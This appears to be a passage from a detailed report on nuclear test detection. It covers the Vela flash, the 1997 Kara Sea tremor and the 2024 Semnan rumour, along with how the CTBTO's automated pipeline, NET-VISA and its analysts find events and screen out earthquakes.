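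Wright and De Geer also point to a fault that the panel's report leaves out. From July 1972 to March 1978, Vela 6911 lost the second half of every recording of a nuclear explosion. Its last complete recording was from June 1972, so nobody knew how the ageing satellite would record a second flash in 1979. China's 0.7-megaton atmospheric test in October 1980 could help answer this, but nobody has said publicly whether Vela 6911 detected it. If the satellite's two sensors also disagreed about the second flash of the Chinese test, that would largely answer the panel's main objection.

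The meteoroid explanation also has problems. Only six of the satellite's 24 solar panels were next to the sensors, and a hit on one of those would throw most of the debris straight out from the panel, away from the sensors' view. A contractor that tried to reproduce the signal with a single drifting particle called the idea "conceivable, but so improbable as to stress reason".

One of Wright and De Geer's arguments is weaker than it looks. Of 83 zoo events, 39 were about as faint as the 1979 flash or fainter, and 3 lasted longer than 100 milliseconds. If faintness and duration are independent, the chance that a zoo event has both properties is

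(39 ÷ 83) × (3 ÷ 83) ≈ 0.017,

or about one in 59. A zoo of 83 should therefore contain one or two such events. The article nevertheless says that one would turn up in every 5,000, which doesn't follow from its own figure. (It looks as if a division by 83 happened twice.) The better argument is about shape. In the published records, no zoo event made both sensors show two humps with the right timing and brightness for a nuclear explosion.

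How often non-nuclear events produced double-humped signals is disputed. Richard Muller, a member of the panel, said at the 2019 meeting that the panel had learned that such signals "were common", and he put the chance of a nuclear explosion at practically zero. De Geer replied that the whole zoo numbered about a hundred, and cited a Los Alamos report that only one earlier non-nuclear signal had looked similar. The old recordings could settle this disagreement about the false-alarm rate, but Wright and De Geer could find complete pairs of Vela zoo curves for only four events.

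### Sheep and hydrophones

The search for other evidence started badly. The Air Force took several days to send aircraft to look for fallout, and the aircraft found none. In November a New Zealand laboratory reported fresh fission products in rainwater, then withdrew the finding within two weeks because its samples were contaminated.

Some evidence that the 1979 flash was a nuclear test came from Australian sheep. Grazing animals concentrate radioactive iodine in their thyroid glands, and an American laboratory that routinely tested these glands found iodine-131 in some from south-eastern Australia in October and November 1979. Half of any iodine-131 decays in about eight days, so it had to be recent. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018), the second part of a reanalysis, concludes that the sheep could have grazed under the fallout of a small test in the southern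 Indian Ocean. According to *Remote detection of nuclear activities* (2018), a summary by the journal Science & Global Security, a cloud from near the Prince Edward Islands, between South Africa and Antarctica, would have crossed southern Australia a few days later, where rain would have carried the fallout to the ground.

Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist on the panel, ridiculed the thyroid data because the detector he saw at the laboratory had no shielding. De Geer and Wright say he was looking at the wrong detector, in a reply excerpted in Garwin (2019), *More from a Ruina-panel Member*. The laboratory remeasured the glands in August 1980 to check whether a longer-lived substance had produced the signal attributed to iodine, and found none.

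Alan Berman, then research director of the US Naval Research Laboratory, led a team of about 30 scientists who searched underwater sound records from American hydrophones. Berman (2019), in *The VELA Incident*, recalls that every hydrophone with a clear path picked up a large signal, and that those behind undersea mountain ranges did not. The team used the differences in arrival time to place an explosion near the Prince Edward Islands. Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said the signals were unique to nuclear explosions at sea and called the Ruina report a "whitewash".

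The Navy team finished its 300-page report on 30 June 1980, after the panel had written its own. The Navy scientists briefed the panel in person that December, and the panel then wrote a supplementary report. The Navy report is still classified, and historians have been unable to find the supplement. Berman acknowledged that the CIA had another sensor system that should have detected a nuclear explosion but detected nothing. He thought the Navy report showed that a test was more likely than not, but not certain.

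His memory isn't always reliable. He also says it was a "smoking gun" that the flash came ten minutes before sunrise on the islands' highest peak, when the United States and the Soviet Union liked to test. But the flash came at 00:53 UTC, which is 3:53 a.m. there, and De Geer and Wright put sunrise 2 hours and 24 minutes later. The Navy's measurements may still be excellent, but a recollection written 40 years later cannot replace them.

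A search through every available instrument's records will also turn up coincidences. The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico picked up a ripple in the upper atmosphere that seemed to come from the right direction, a match with a one-in-50 chance of occurring by accident. Anyone who checks 50 unrelated records should expect one match that good. The Navy team itself rejected the ripple as evidence. Garwin complained that under one intelligence briefer's method, any random data, whether for or against an explosion, would have counted as support for one.

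The agreement between light, sound and iodine is harder to dismiss, because their sources of error are so different. A test is now the more likely explanation. The agreement is not quite as strong as three separate detections, though, because the Navy team used the satellite's detection to choose what time to search, and the fallout calculation starts from a suspected site and tests whether wind from there could have reached the sheep. In 2019 Garwin still held to the panel's judgment, but he said that he would change his mind on new evidence and that he wished the panel had had the Navy report. Precise arrival times from several hydrophones, which have existed since 1980, could come close to settling the matter.

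### Who wanted no test

A confirmed test would have caused serious diplomatic problems for the Carter administration. The main suspects were Israel and South Africa, perhaps acting together. Carter had brokered a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel six months earlier, and a finding against Israel would have brought pressure for sanctions under American law. The administration was also trying to negotiate limits on South Africa's nuclear programme. In January 1980, after receiving the panel's preliminary conclusions, the secretary of state ordered those talks to resume.

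None of this shows that the panel slanted its findings. Muller called the idea of political pressure on such scientists laughable, and Garwin said that the members he knew well would have resigned first. John Despres, then the CIA's senior intelligence officer for nuclear proliferation, gave perhaps the most plausible account. He said nobody needed to apply pressure, because the government would have wanted far more proof before acting than the intelligence could supply.

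The panel's assignment mattered more than its members' motives. An analyst from Lawrence Livermore recalled asking Ruina in 1985 why the panel had not listed the possible explanations with probabilities that added up to one. Ruina answered that his job had been to see whether there was any explanation other than a nuclear explosion. Muller objected that Ruina was not speaking for the rest of the panel. With a hundred unexplained signals on record, some other explanation will nearly always be available. To compare the explanations fairly, the panel would also have had to estimate how likely the meteoroid was to produce this particular signal.

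Carter doesn't seem to have been persuaded. On 27 February 1980 he wrote in his diary of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb at sea. Israel has denied it, and no official source in either country has confirmed a test.

### The tremor under the Kara Sea

Officials in 1979 had reasons to prefer a harmless explanation, whereas in August 1997 the CIA had a reason to be suspicious, because Russia was conducting weapons-related experiments at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic nuclear test site, less than a year after signing the CTBT. On 16 August, seismic stations recorded a small event in the same region, with a magnitude between 3.3 and 3.8.

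CIA analysts at first told senior officials that the event was a nuclear explosion, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. The Washington Times reported the suspicion on 28 August. In a statement quoted by the Arms Control Association, the administration then said that an event "with explosive characteristics" had occurred "in the vicinity" of the test range. Such a small event is hard to locate precisely, so "vicinity" could cover a wide area. Under the Semipalatinsk formula given earlier, a magnitude of 3.6 would mean a yield of about 70 tons, but this extrapolates far below the explosions used to calibrate the formula.

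More accurate locations soon dispelled the suspicion. S waves travel more slowly than P waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. At typical speeds along these paths of 8 kilometres per second for P waves and 4.6 for S waves, the gap grows by about seven seconds every 80 kilometres. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* compared the gap at KEV, a station in northern Finland, with the gaps from past nuclear explosions at the Russian site and found that the new event had to be at least 80 kilometres farther east. Because the past explosions had known locations and their waves had taken similar paths, errors in the assumed wave speeds largely cancelled out.

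A single station gives an event's distance but only a poor estimate of its direction. Adding data from KBS, a station on Spitsbergen, placed the event beneath the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres south-east of the test site. Norwegian seismologists had reached much the same answer with a wider set of stations. Ringdal (1997) reports that they could very quickly confirm a location at least 100 kilometres from the site, with a formal uncertainty of about 10 kilometres. They could not determine the depth.

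Richards and Kim (1997), seismologists at Columbia University writing in *Nature*, say that within days their colleagues had located the event in a place where it could only have been an earthquake. One official was still calling it "unresolved" in late September, although a classified Air Force study had by then concluded that it was most likely a small earthquake about 130 kilometres from the test site. Nilsen (1997) described that study on 19 September for Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group.

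The CIA convened outside experts and published their conclusions on 4 November, 80 days after the tremor. It reported that the event was almost certainly unconnected with the work at the test site and "was not nuclear", but that seismic data could not show for certain whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. The CIA could rule out a nuclear test without settling that question because the case against one did not rest on the waveforms alone. A secret test under the sea would have needed a ship, drilling or a device on the seabed. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, a Washington Post article from that October, reports no sign of drilling or other unusual activity in the Kara Sea and no sound of an underwater blast.

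The original suspicion was reasonable, since a tremor at a test site during weapons experiments deserves attention. The same concern arises with the disputed 2020 event near China's Lop Nor site. But the activity was a reason to suspect an event at the site itself. Officials kept treating the coincidence as evidence even after the tremor was placed 100 kilometres out to sea, when the experiments on land provided very little evidence about its cause.

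Russian statements did not help settle the dispute. A spokesman for the atomic energy ministry told Bellona (1997) that current activities at the site complied with the treaty, while the minister said that the site "was closed down". The spokesman also gave the tremor a magnitude of 1 or 2, far below other estimates. Moscow was right that the tremor came from under the Kara Sea, but its statements alone were weak evidence.

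The alarm was most useful to opponents of the CTBT, which needed a two-thirds majority in the US Senate. The Federation of American Scientists expected the event to play a key part in the debate over whether the treaty could be verified. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya* records that Russia's foreign ministry publicly linked the accusation to the Senate debate. The timing makes that suspicion understandable but doesn't show why anyone leaked the story. According to the Post article, some officials and independent scientists thought the correction was slow because the CIA and senior policymakers were reluctant to admit a mistake.

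Sceptics of the treaty could point out that experts had spent months on one small tremor and still could not prove from its waves that it was an earthquake. Supporters could answer that seismologists had located it within days, and that an on-site inspection, had the treaty been in force, could have helped resolve any remaining doubt. The supporters had the better case on this event, since the evidence that cleared Russia was available long before the government accepted it. But the sceptics had a point about smaller events, which fewer stations would record.

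### A rumour from Semnan

The next accusation came from social media users rather than a government. On 5 October 2024, a magnitude 4.5 earthquake struck Semnan province in northern Iran while Israel was threatening to attack Iranian nuclear and oil facilities. Within minutes, users were calling it a secret nuclear test. The Cradle's news story *Iran earthquake sparks speculation of covert nuclear weapons test* cited unnamed Iranian sources who said high-level officials were discussing the possibility.

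The CTBTO said its stations had detected two events in Iran that day and that both were earthquakes. It placed both in northern Semnan, but the coordinates it gave are about 500 kilometres apart. The following February, a team led by Johns Hopkins University published *The propagation of seismic waves, misinformation, and disinformation* in the journal *Seismica*. According to Gizmodo's *Scientists Debunk Claim That Iran’s 2024 Earthquake Was a Nuclear Weapons Test*, the researchers found that the supposed test was an ordinary earthquake and warned that people could use false scientific claims as a weapon during international crises.

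The rumour appealed both to people who wanted an attack on Iran, because a test would have been a reason to act quickly, and to Iran's admirers, because it would have meant that the country finally had a deterrent. The Iranian government had an obvious interest in denying it, and Nour News, an outlet affiliated with Iran's Supreme National Security Council, reportedly dismissed the "rumours". But foreign stations had recorded the seismic waves, so researchers outside Iran could check for themselves. This evidence settled the scientific question, though Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has since had to answer similar claims about other Iranian earthquakes.

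## The automatic bulletin in Vienna and the analysts who correct it

Experts who argued about the Vela flash and the Kara Sea tremor had months to study each event. The IDC in Vienna processes more than a hundred events a day, and if its software and its analysts both miss an explosion, no state will learn of it from the IDC.

### Three trials before the treaty

Scientists designed much of this system while governments were still arguing about whether to have a ban. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, at Sweden's suggestion, to work out how countries could pool their seismic data. The group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, which made it easier for seismologists from both sides of the Cold War to work together.

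They ran three worldwide trials. In 1984 the participants mainly exchanged measurements that each country had taken from its own recordings, such as arrival times and amplitudes. In 1991 they exchanged many more of the recordings themselves, and four data centres, in Washington, Moscow, Stockholm and Canberra, had to reconcile their lists of events. The trial that began in January 1995 used a single centre near Washington, which received data continuously from the main stations. That centre became the prototype for the IDC, so the negotiators who finished the treaty in 1996 already had a working example of what they were writing down. Routine analysis at the IDC began in 2000, as Saragiotis, Le Bras and colleagues note in *Machine learning prospects for automatic SHI processing*, a talk that CTBTO staff gave in 2021. (SHI stands for seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound.)

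### From a recording to an event

The ground is never still, so the software first has to pick out signals from the background. At each seismic station, it averages the strength of the motion over a short window, typically about a second, and over a much longer one, then divides the first average by the second. When the ratio passes a threshold, the software records a detection. If the background averages 2 nanometres and a wave raises the short-term average to 8, the ratio is 4. At a noisy station with a background of 6 nanometres, the same wave would probably go undetected.

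A high ratio shows only that the shaking grew stronger, which a passing lorry can also cause. The software therefore measures each detection's time, size and direction, along with how fast the wave swept across the station, which helps to show how far it has come. At stations with a single instrument, the early IDC system used small neural networks to label the type of wave. Saragiotis and colleagues describe three of them in a chain, with about 300 connections in all, which separated noise from P waves, S waves and waves that had crossed an ocean. (Neural networks that class whole events as explosions or earthquakes do a different job.)

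The harder problem is association, or working out which detections at different stations came from the same event. The IDC has done this since 2001 with a program called Global Association. The program divides the Earth's surface into a grid, calculates when a wave from each cell would reach each station, and looks for detections that match those times. The same detections often match several cells, so the program builds many overlapping candidate events and discards the weaker ones using rules that are slow and difficult to tune.

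The program runs three times and produces three Standard Event Lists. SEL1 comes out after one hour and uses the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. The system then requests recordings from auxiliary stations that might help with the events on that list. SEL2, after four hours, adds these recordings and data from infrasound, which travels slowly. SEL3, after six hours, adds late data and is the automatic bulletin that the analysts review. If the early lists miss a small event, they don't trigger a request for the auxiliary recordings that might have revealed it.

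Analysts go through SEL3 event by event. They correct arrival times, add signals that the software missed, separate events that it ran together and reject events whose signals do not belong together. They also search for missed events with a tool called the scanner. Every event they accept goes into the Late Event Bulletin. The better-recorded events also go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin, the main product for member states.

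An event on land needs signals from at least three primary stations and a score of at least 4.6 to enter the reviewed bulletin. Each arrival time counts as one point, and measurements of direction and speed add to the total. To build an event, the software needs only 3.55 points, which two stations can supply.

### How often the software is wrong

In 2009 Procopio, Young and Lewis, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, analyzed nearly 11 years of IDC output in *Using Machine Learning to Improve the Efficiency and Effectiveness*. The software had built 421,244 events, about 118 a day, and analysts rejected 53 percent of them. Analysts also added 30,606 events that the software had missed, which made up 13 percent of the reviewed bulletin.

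Later figures are similar or worse. In *Ground-based Nuclear Detonation Detection (GNDD)*, a presentation on US government research, Merchant (2019) says that automated bulletins may contain up to 50 percent false events and miss roughly 25 percent of the events in the final bulletin.

| Figures for | Automatic events absent from the reviewed bulletin | Reviewed events that the software missed |
|---|---|---|
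| 1999 to 2009 | 53% | 13% |
| Automated bulletins in general, 2019 | up to 50% | about 25% |
| IDC, July 2018 to July 2019 | 56% | 30% |

The rise from 13 to 30 percent doesn't necessarily mean that the software got worse, because the two figures use different definitions of a missed event. Procopio and colleagues counted events that analysts had built from scratch. The IDC later counted a reviewed event as missed unless an automatic event shared some of its signals and roughly matched it in place and time. If an analyst moved an automatic event across an ocean and replaced most of its signals, that event could count as missed under the IDC's definition but not under the earlier one.

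The 53 percent figure probably also overstates how often the software reports events that never happened. Of the SEL3 events built from two stations, 85 percent did not reach the reviewed bulletin, but analysts could include these events only if they found a third station that had recorded them. Some of the rejected events must have been real but too poorly recorded to qualify.

The software is designed to err in this direction. Over the same 11 years it recorded 45 million detections and used only 9 percent of them in SEL3 events. Procopio and colleagues explain that missing an important detection is far worse than recording a false one. A false event in this sense is also much less serious than a false alarm about a nuclear test, since an analyst can delete it.

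None of these percentages can be compared with the false-alarm rate in the earlier made-up example, which was 0.1 percent of innocent events. Procopio and colleagues point out in an earlier draft that nobody can count the events the software could have built wrongly but didn't, so a false-alarm rate for association has no denominator.

In 2020, analysts changed the times of more than 300,000 automatically measured arrivals, 73 percent of the total, according to Saragiotis and colleagues. At the ten seconds per arrival that the researchers assume, this would take one person more than 800 hours, or about half a working year, and some arrivals take much longer to analyze.

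### Teaching software to recognise false events

Procopio and colleagues trained classifiers on the analysts' past decisions to try to delete the automatic events that analysts would reject. They described each event by 18 numbers, such as its estimated depth, the number of stations that recorded it and the average strength of its signals relative to noise. They used half of the events for training and the other half for testing.

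| Method | False events it would remove | Real events it would throw away | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio alone | 40.5% | 9.0% | 65.7% |
| Number of signals used in the location | 88.4% | 34.5% | 76.9% |
| Decision tree using both | 86.2% | 29.8% | 78.2% |
| Support vector machine, all 18 numbers | 85.6% | 27.8% | 78.9% |
| Random forest, all 18 numbers | 84.2% | 18.2% | 83.1% |

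The random forest, which combines the votes of 30 decision trees, did best overall, but a one-line rule that rejects any event located with four signals or fewer came within about six percentage points of it. The serious problem is the error rate in the third column. Applied to the whole archive, the random forest's rate would have discarded about 36,000 real events, more than the software had missed in the first place. Procopio and colleagues concluded that the results were not good enough to use and recommended training future models to treat losing a real event as much worse than keeping a false one.

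Two years later Le Bras, Russell and colleagues (2011), in *Machine Learning at the CTBTO*, tested a similar classifier from the University of California, Berkeley. This program gave each event a score for the analysts to consider, so a mistake would not by itself remove a real event. It was right more than 80 percent of the time when its training data came from shortly before the test, but performance fell by 25 to 30 percent when the data came from a different period.

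Le Bras and colleagues attributed the drop to changes in the network. A new station changes which signals the software receives and how it combines them into events, so patterns learned from the older network become unreliable, even if the earthquakes themselves have not changed. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it processes in use. Le Bras and colleagues recommended retraining whenever the network changed, but this had to wait until analysts had reviewed enough data from the altered network.

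### NET-VISA

Deleting false events cannot help with the ones that the software never built. NET-VISA, which began as a joint project between the CTBTO and Berkeley researchers in 2009, replaces the association step itself. It looks for the set of events that best explains all the detections in a period, using Bayes' rule:

P(events given detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections given events).

The first factor on the right is the prior, which reflects where events usually happen and how large they are. The second depends on how likely each station was to detect the proposed events, how well the arrival times and directions fit, and how many stray detections the station normally produces.

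Stations that record nothing also provide evidence. If a station had a 90 percent chance of detecting a proposed event but recorded nothing, that result would be ten times as likely without the event as with it, so it would cut the event's odds by a factor of ten. Two such stations, if independent, would cut the odds by a factor of a hundred.

NET-VISA can't try every possible set of events because there are far too many. It starts by treating each detection as a P wave and proposing an event that could have caused it. It tries 100 random changes to the event's place, time and magnitude and keeps the best. It also moves detections from one event to another, and deletes an event if noise explains its signals better. The program repeats these steps until it has a good set, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

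The version of NET-VISA that the IDC put into use estimated how stations behave from the previous 60 days of the analysts' work and updated those estimates every week. The developers chose 60 days by testing several periods and scoring the results, with a missed event weighted ten times as heavily as a false one.

Le Bras and colleagues compared it with Global Association on a week of data from March 2009, using the Late Event Bulletin as the standard:

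| Magnitude (mb) | Events in the analysts' list | Found by Global Association | Found by NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 74 | 64.9% | 86.5% |
| 2 to 3 | 36 | 50.0% | 77.8% |
| 3 to 4 | 558 | 66.5% | 86.4% |
| Above 4 | 164 | 86.6% | 93.3% |

Global Association missed about 253 of the 832 events, and NET-VISA missed about 105. Global Association missed 22 events in a week even above magnitude 4, which would be about a quarter of a kiloton by the Semipalatinsk formula. Analysts had to find those events themselves.

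The improvement held up in daily use between July 2018 and July 2019, when NET-VISA found 86 percent of the events in the reviewed bulletin and Global Association found 70 percent. NET-VISA's share of false events was only slightly lower, as 53 percent of its events had no match in the reviewed bulletin, compared with 56 percent for the older program. Since NET-VISA also builds about 14 percent more events, it probably gives analysts slightly more false ones to reject. Saragiotis and colleagues nevertheless list a lower workload among its benefits. They could still be right, because NET-VISA tends to attach more of the right stations to each event, which leaves analysts less to repair.

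A program that learns where earthquakes happen might reject a nuclear test in a place that has none, so the developers allowed for some chance of an event anywhere on Earth. Le Bras and colleagues then trained NET-VISA on data that ended before North Korea's test of May 2009 and ran it on that test. It linked the explosion to 53 stations, while Global Association had linked it to 39. For the 2013 test, the unusual location lowered the program's score by only 12.7, to 821.5 on a logarithmic scale.

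These results are reassuring about explosions of that size but less so about very small ones, because a strong total score comes from many stations. Location scores in a year of data ranged from −4.4 to −23.8. A 19-point difference hardly matters for an event that dozens of stations recorded, but it could matter for one that only three recorded.

### Looking for repeats

Both association programs work from detections, so neither can use a wave that was too weak to trigger one. Waveform cross-correlation goes back to the recording itself and looks for a shape that the station has recorded before. Two events at nearly the same place send waves along nearly the same path, and the recordings can look almost identical even if one event is much smaller. For a stored recording x and a new stretch of data y, with their averages removed, the correlation is

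c = Σxᵢyᵢ ÷ √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²).

It equals 1 when the shapes match exactly, whatever their sizes, and is usually near 0 for unrelated noise. Because the method compares the whole shape, it can find signals that barely rise above the background.

Merchant describes a search that used small earthquakes recorded after North Korea's 2017 test as templates. The search found more than 30 further events near the test site, 13 of which the researchers could locate. Another project used many templates at once at a single station in a Utah mining region. In preliminary results from a year of data, it was very good at rejecting other signals. Sandia also worked with the CTBTO and NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic institute, on aftershock sequences, which can overwhelm analysts with hundreds of similar events.

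The method's main limitation is that it needs a recording of a similar earlier event. It therefore suits a known test site but is of little use for a first explosion at a new one. Even at a known site, the match is imperfect. Merchant reports that when researchers compared recordings of North Korea's 2006 and 2013 tests, the ordinary correlation detector performed worse than theory had predicted. A modified detector that allows for partial mismatches came closer to its own predicted performance.

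### What is running in 2026

NET-VISA has produced a bulletin alongside the standard one since July 2017. Since January 2018, all the analysts have reviewed the list from Global Association first and then the additional events that NET-VISA proposes. In a trial on five days of data, they accepted 75 of 177 proposals, and 33 of the 75 were good enough for the reviewed bulletin. After the change, the Late Event Bulletin grew by 4.6 percent, or about seven events a day. So far NET-VISA has given the analysts more work, because they review its proposals in addition to the Global Association list.

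In 2021 Saragiotis and colleagues expected NET-VISA to replace Global Association "soon". *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports that the IDC was by then testing it as a complete pipeline, with an analyst judging the results. In 2025 Working Group B, the member states' committee on verification, agreed that analysts should start from NET-VISA's bulletin. CTBTO announces this approval in its annual report of June 2026 but does not say that the switch has taken place. The arrangement publicly confirmed in 2026 is therefore still the one from 2018, although reversing the two programs' roles is now approved.

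The approved version would also be trained differently. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on roughly five to ten years of data and then leaving the result in place for a year or more. This should make the bulletin more consistent from month to month, but the system may respond more slowly when stations change, which is what hurt the Berkeley classifier.

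Cross-correlation is further from routine use. In 2025 the CTBTO was still working on software that compares new events with past ones for "expert technical analysis", a service that the treaty's protocol provides for. Experts can also reprocess old recordings when a question comes up later. They did this in 2026 with data from June 2020, after an accusation that China had secretly tested that month.

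The analysts' tools are old. In a September 2025 poster, *Progress on the modernization of the IDC seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data*, Arnal, Zachar and colleagues describe the IDC's processing code as brittle and expensive to maintain. The analysts' review program depends on technology that is losing support in modern operating systems. Its replacement will be in development until 2028. CTBTO arranged for outside testers to try the latest version in 2026, along with a new program for locating events.

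### When the analysts miss something

The analysts' corrections fix the day's list, and researchers also used them to train NET-VISA and the Berkeley classifier and to score how well each program agreed with the analysts. This is reasonable, since experienced analysts are usually right when they overrule the software, but it makes the analysts' own mistakes hard to see.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 real events occur and the analysts list 80. One program finds 72 of those 80 and 10 of the 20 that the analysts missed. It scores 90 percent against the analysts' list, and its 10 extra discoveries count as false events. Another program finds 76 of the 80 and none of the other 20. It scores 95 percent and appears to raise fewer false events, although it found 76 real events and the first program found 82.

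Training can make this worse. If analysts regularly leave out a certain kind of small event, the program treats its signals as noise, as it does all leftover signals, and learns that such signals are usually noise. Random oversights would do little harm, but if analysts consistently missed the same kind of event, perhaps in a region with few stations, the software could learn to miss it too without any effect on its score.

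Direct evidence shows that analysts miss real events. Before NET-VISA went into use, two analysts took three days of data that the IDC had already reviewed and checked 116 additional events that the program proposed. They accepted 42, of which 6 met the standard for the reviewed bulletin. Most of the 42 events were too poorly recorded to qualify, but the first review had missed about two qualifying events a day.

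Le Bras and colleagues say that the analysts' list is not exactly the truth. They also compared a week of the list with regional catalogues, which draw on many more local stations. The first number in each pair below is how many listed events the regional catalogue confirmed.

| Region | Events in regional catalogue | Analysts' list | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental United States | 33 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 35 |
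| Japan | 1,565 | 29 of 29 | 33 of 52 |
| Europe | 101 | 5 of 10 | 11 of 43 |
| Central Asia | 101 | 35 of 74 | 50 of 166 |

NET-VISA had 101 confirmed events and the analysts had 73, so at least 28 of its correct finds would have counted as errors under the usual scoring. It also listed 195 events that no regional catalogue confirmed. Some of these may have been real, since the catalogues have gaps, but it would be generous to assume that most were. The totals for Japan are low mostly because a sparse global network cannot record most of the tiny earthquakes that a dense national one does.

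Given enough time, analysts can find far more events than they normally list. Merchant describes a reference catalogue for two weeks in May 2010, built from the treaty network's own seismic stations. It contains 11,378 events and took ten months of analyst time. At the average rate for that April and May, the Late Event Bulletin would have had about 1,200 events in two weeks. Most of the extra events are probably very small, and finding them every day would take about 20 analysts with no other duties. A program that found them would get no credit for it if it were tested against the Late Event Bulletin.

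The analysts also start from the software's list, so their work isn't independent of it. Le Bras and colleagues thought this probably influenced the analysts' decisions and biased comparisons in favour of Global Association, which had produced the list. They suggested having two equally experienced analysts process the same few days, each starting from a different program's list. Once NET-VISA supplies the starting list, the bias will favour NET-VISA, which will eventually learn from decisions it influenced. Training on many years of older data should delay this, because analysts started from Global Association's list for most of those years.

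Nearly all of these figures describe earthquakes. Global Association has automatically detected every announced North Korean test since 2006. The first had a magnitude of 4.1 and produced 13 signals good enough to use in locating it. But six large explosions at one site are weak evidence of how the system would handle a much smaller one elsewhere.

One check, threshold monitoring, doesn't depend on the analysts' judgments. It uses the noise measured at each station to estimate the largest event that could have happened at a given place and time without standing out from that noise. The IDC put an improved version from NORSAR into internal operation in 2025, and Arnal and colleagues report that it gives a result every ten seconds instead of an hourly average. An analyst can use it to see when a large earthquake or a station failure left part of the world poorly covered, but not whether an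 event below the threshold happened there.

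## The rule that screens out earthquakes, and who judges the rest

After the analysts finish the reviewed bulletin, the IDC applies a few simple rules to set aside events that look natural, a step it calls event screening. An event stays on the list when the rules don't show that it was natural. That alone doesn't make it suspicious, and none of the rules classifies an event as a nuclear test.

The IDC's null hypothesis is that each event was an explosion, and it checks whether the data contradict this. *mb Variations* (2021), a conference abstract, defines screening as rejecting the hypothesis that an event was an underground explosion at a single point. Failing to reject that hypothesis is very weak evidence for it, because the data from a poorly recorded earthquake usually won't contradict it either.

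The presumption favors keeping an event on the list because wrongly removing a nuclear explosion is a much worse mistake than keeping a harmless event. *Sources of Error and the Statistical Formulation of Ms* (Anderson, Patton and colleagues, 2011) warns that wrongly removing an explosion could have political, financial or even military consequences. The IDC therefore keeps the chance of that mistake very small and accepts that many harmless events will stay on the list. The treaty's protocol leaves the final judgment on any event to the member states. A state can also ask the IDC to apply the state's own criteria in addition to the standard ones.

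### The line between mb and Ms

The most effective rule, according to Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, a handbook chapter written mostly by IDC staff, is the comparison of body-wave magnitude (mb) with surface-wave magnitude (Ms). Bowers and Selby (2009), in *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, give the original version. An event looks like an earthquake if

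Ms > 1.25 mb − 2.2.

The left side is the strength of the surface waves that stations recorded. The right side is the highest surface-wave magnitude that counts as explosion-like for an event with that mb. The 1.25 sets how quickly this limit rises as mb increases, and the 2.2 lowers it by a fixed amount.

For an mb of 5.0, the limit is 1.25 × 5.0 − 2.2 = 4.05. A hypothetical but typical earthquake with an mb of 5.0 and an Ms of 4.8 is 0.75 above the limit, so the IDC would screen it out. India's nuclear test of 11 May 1998 also had an mb of 5.0, but its Ms was only 3.3, which is 0.75 below the limit, so the test stays on the list. The earthquake's surface waves would have about 30 times the amplitude of the test's.

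The IDC applies the line as a statistical test that allows for measurement error. The rule also needs an Ms, which small events often don't have. The IDC's prototype bulletin gave no Ms for the Indian test, and an American bulletin misled several researchers by attributing surface waves from a different event to the test. The rule cannot screen out an event that has no Ms, such as North Korea's first test in 2006, whose surface waves were too weak for the IDC to measure, as *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021) notes.

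### Depth, water and P-to-S ratios

Deep earthquakes also produce weak surface waves, so the mb-Ms rule tends to leave them on the list. The depth rule can remove an event if it was deeper than 10 kilometres with 97.5 percent confidence, after an extra allowance of perhaps 20 kilometres for errors in the model of the Earth. Suppose the margin of error on a depth estimate is 15 kilometres. An event at an estimated 50 kilometres would then be at least 50 − 15 − 20 = 15 kilometres down, and the IDC could set it aside. Nobody could have put a bomb 40 kilometres down, but an event at that estimated depth would stay on the list because the same calculation gives a minimum of only 5 kilometres.

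Another rule screens out events under sufficiently deep water if hydrophones with a clear path to the site recorded no explosion-like signal. Underwater explosions also produce seismic waves very efficiently. When the Russian submarine Kursk sank in the Barents Sea in August 2000, the larger of two explosions on board was equivalent to only about five tons of TNT, but seismic stations as far away as Alaska detected it.

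The last rule uses the P-to-S ratio at frequencies of 6 to 8 hertz, measured at stations roughly 330 to 1,900 kilometres away. It depends on software pairing P and S waves from the same event. After Pakistan's nuclear test of 28 May 1998, an automatic process combined P waves from a nearby earthquake with S waves from the explosion, and the explosion appeared to fail the explosion criterion. Bowers and Selby attribute this to the mismatch rather than to the ratio itself.

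The depth rule screens out about 15 percent of the events in the reviewed bulletin. The mb-Ms rule screens out about 40 percent, according to *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets* (Ogden, Selby and colleagues, 2025). Some events meet both criteria, so together the two rules would remove between 40 and 55 percent. The IDC screens events with an mb of at least 3.5, which includes more than 20,000 earthquakes a year. If the percentages hold for those earthquakes, 9,000 to 12,000 of them stay on the list every year. In most years, none of the events on the list is a nuclear test.

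### The earthquake near Lop Nor

On 13 March 2003, an event with an mb of 4.3 occurred near Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site. Twenty-one stations of the treaty network recorded its P waves, which were remarkably simple. At the distant stations the ground first moved upward, as it does after an explosion. The reviewed bulletin listed no Ms for the event, so the most effective screening rule could not be applied.

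Seismologists at Blacknest, the British centre that analyzes treaty data for the UK government, went back to the recordings with a method that can measure surface waves at periods other than the standard 20 seconds. They obtained an Ms of 3.63 from 12 stations. The original limit for an mb of 4.3 is about 3.18, so the event was well within the earthquake range.

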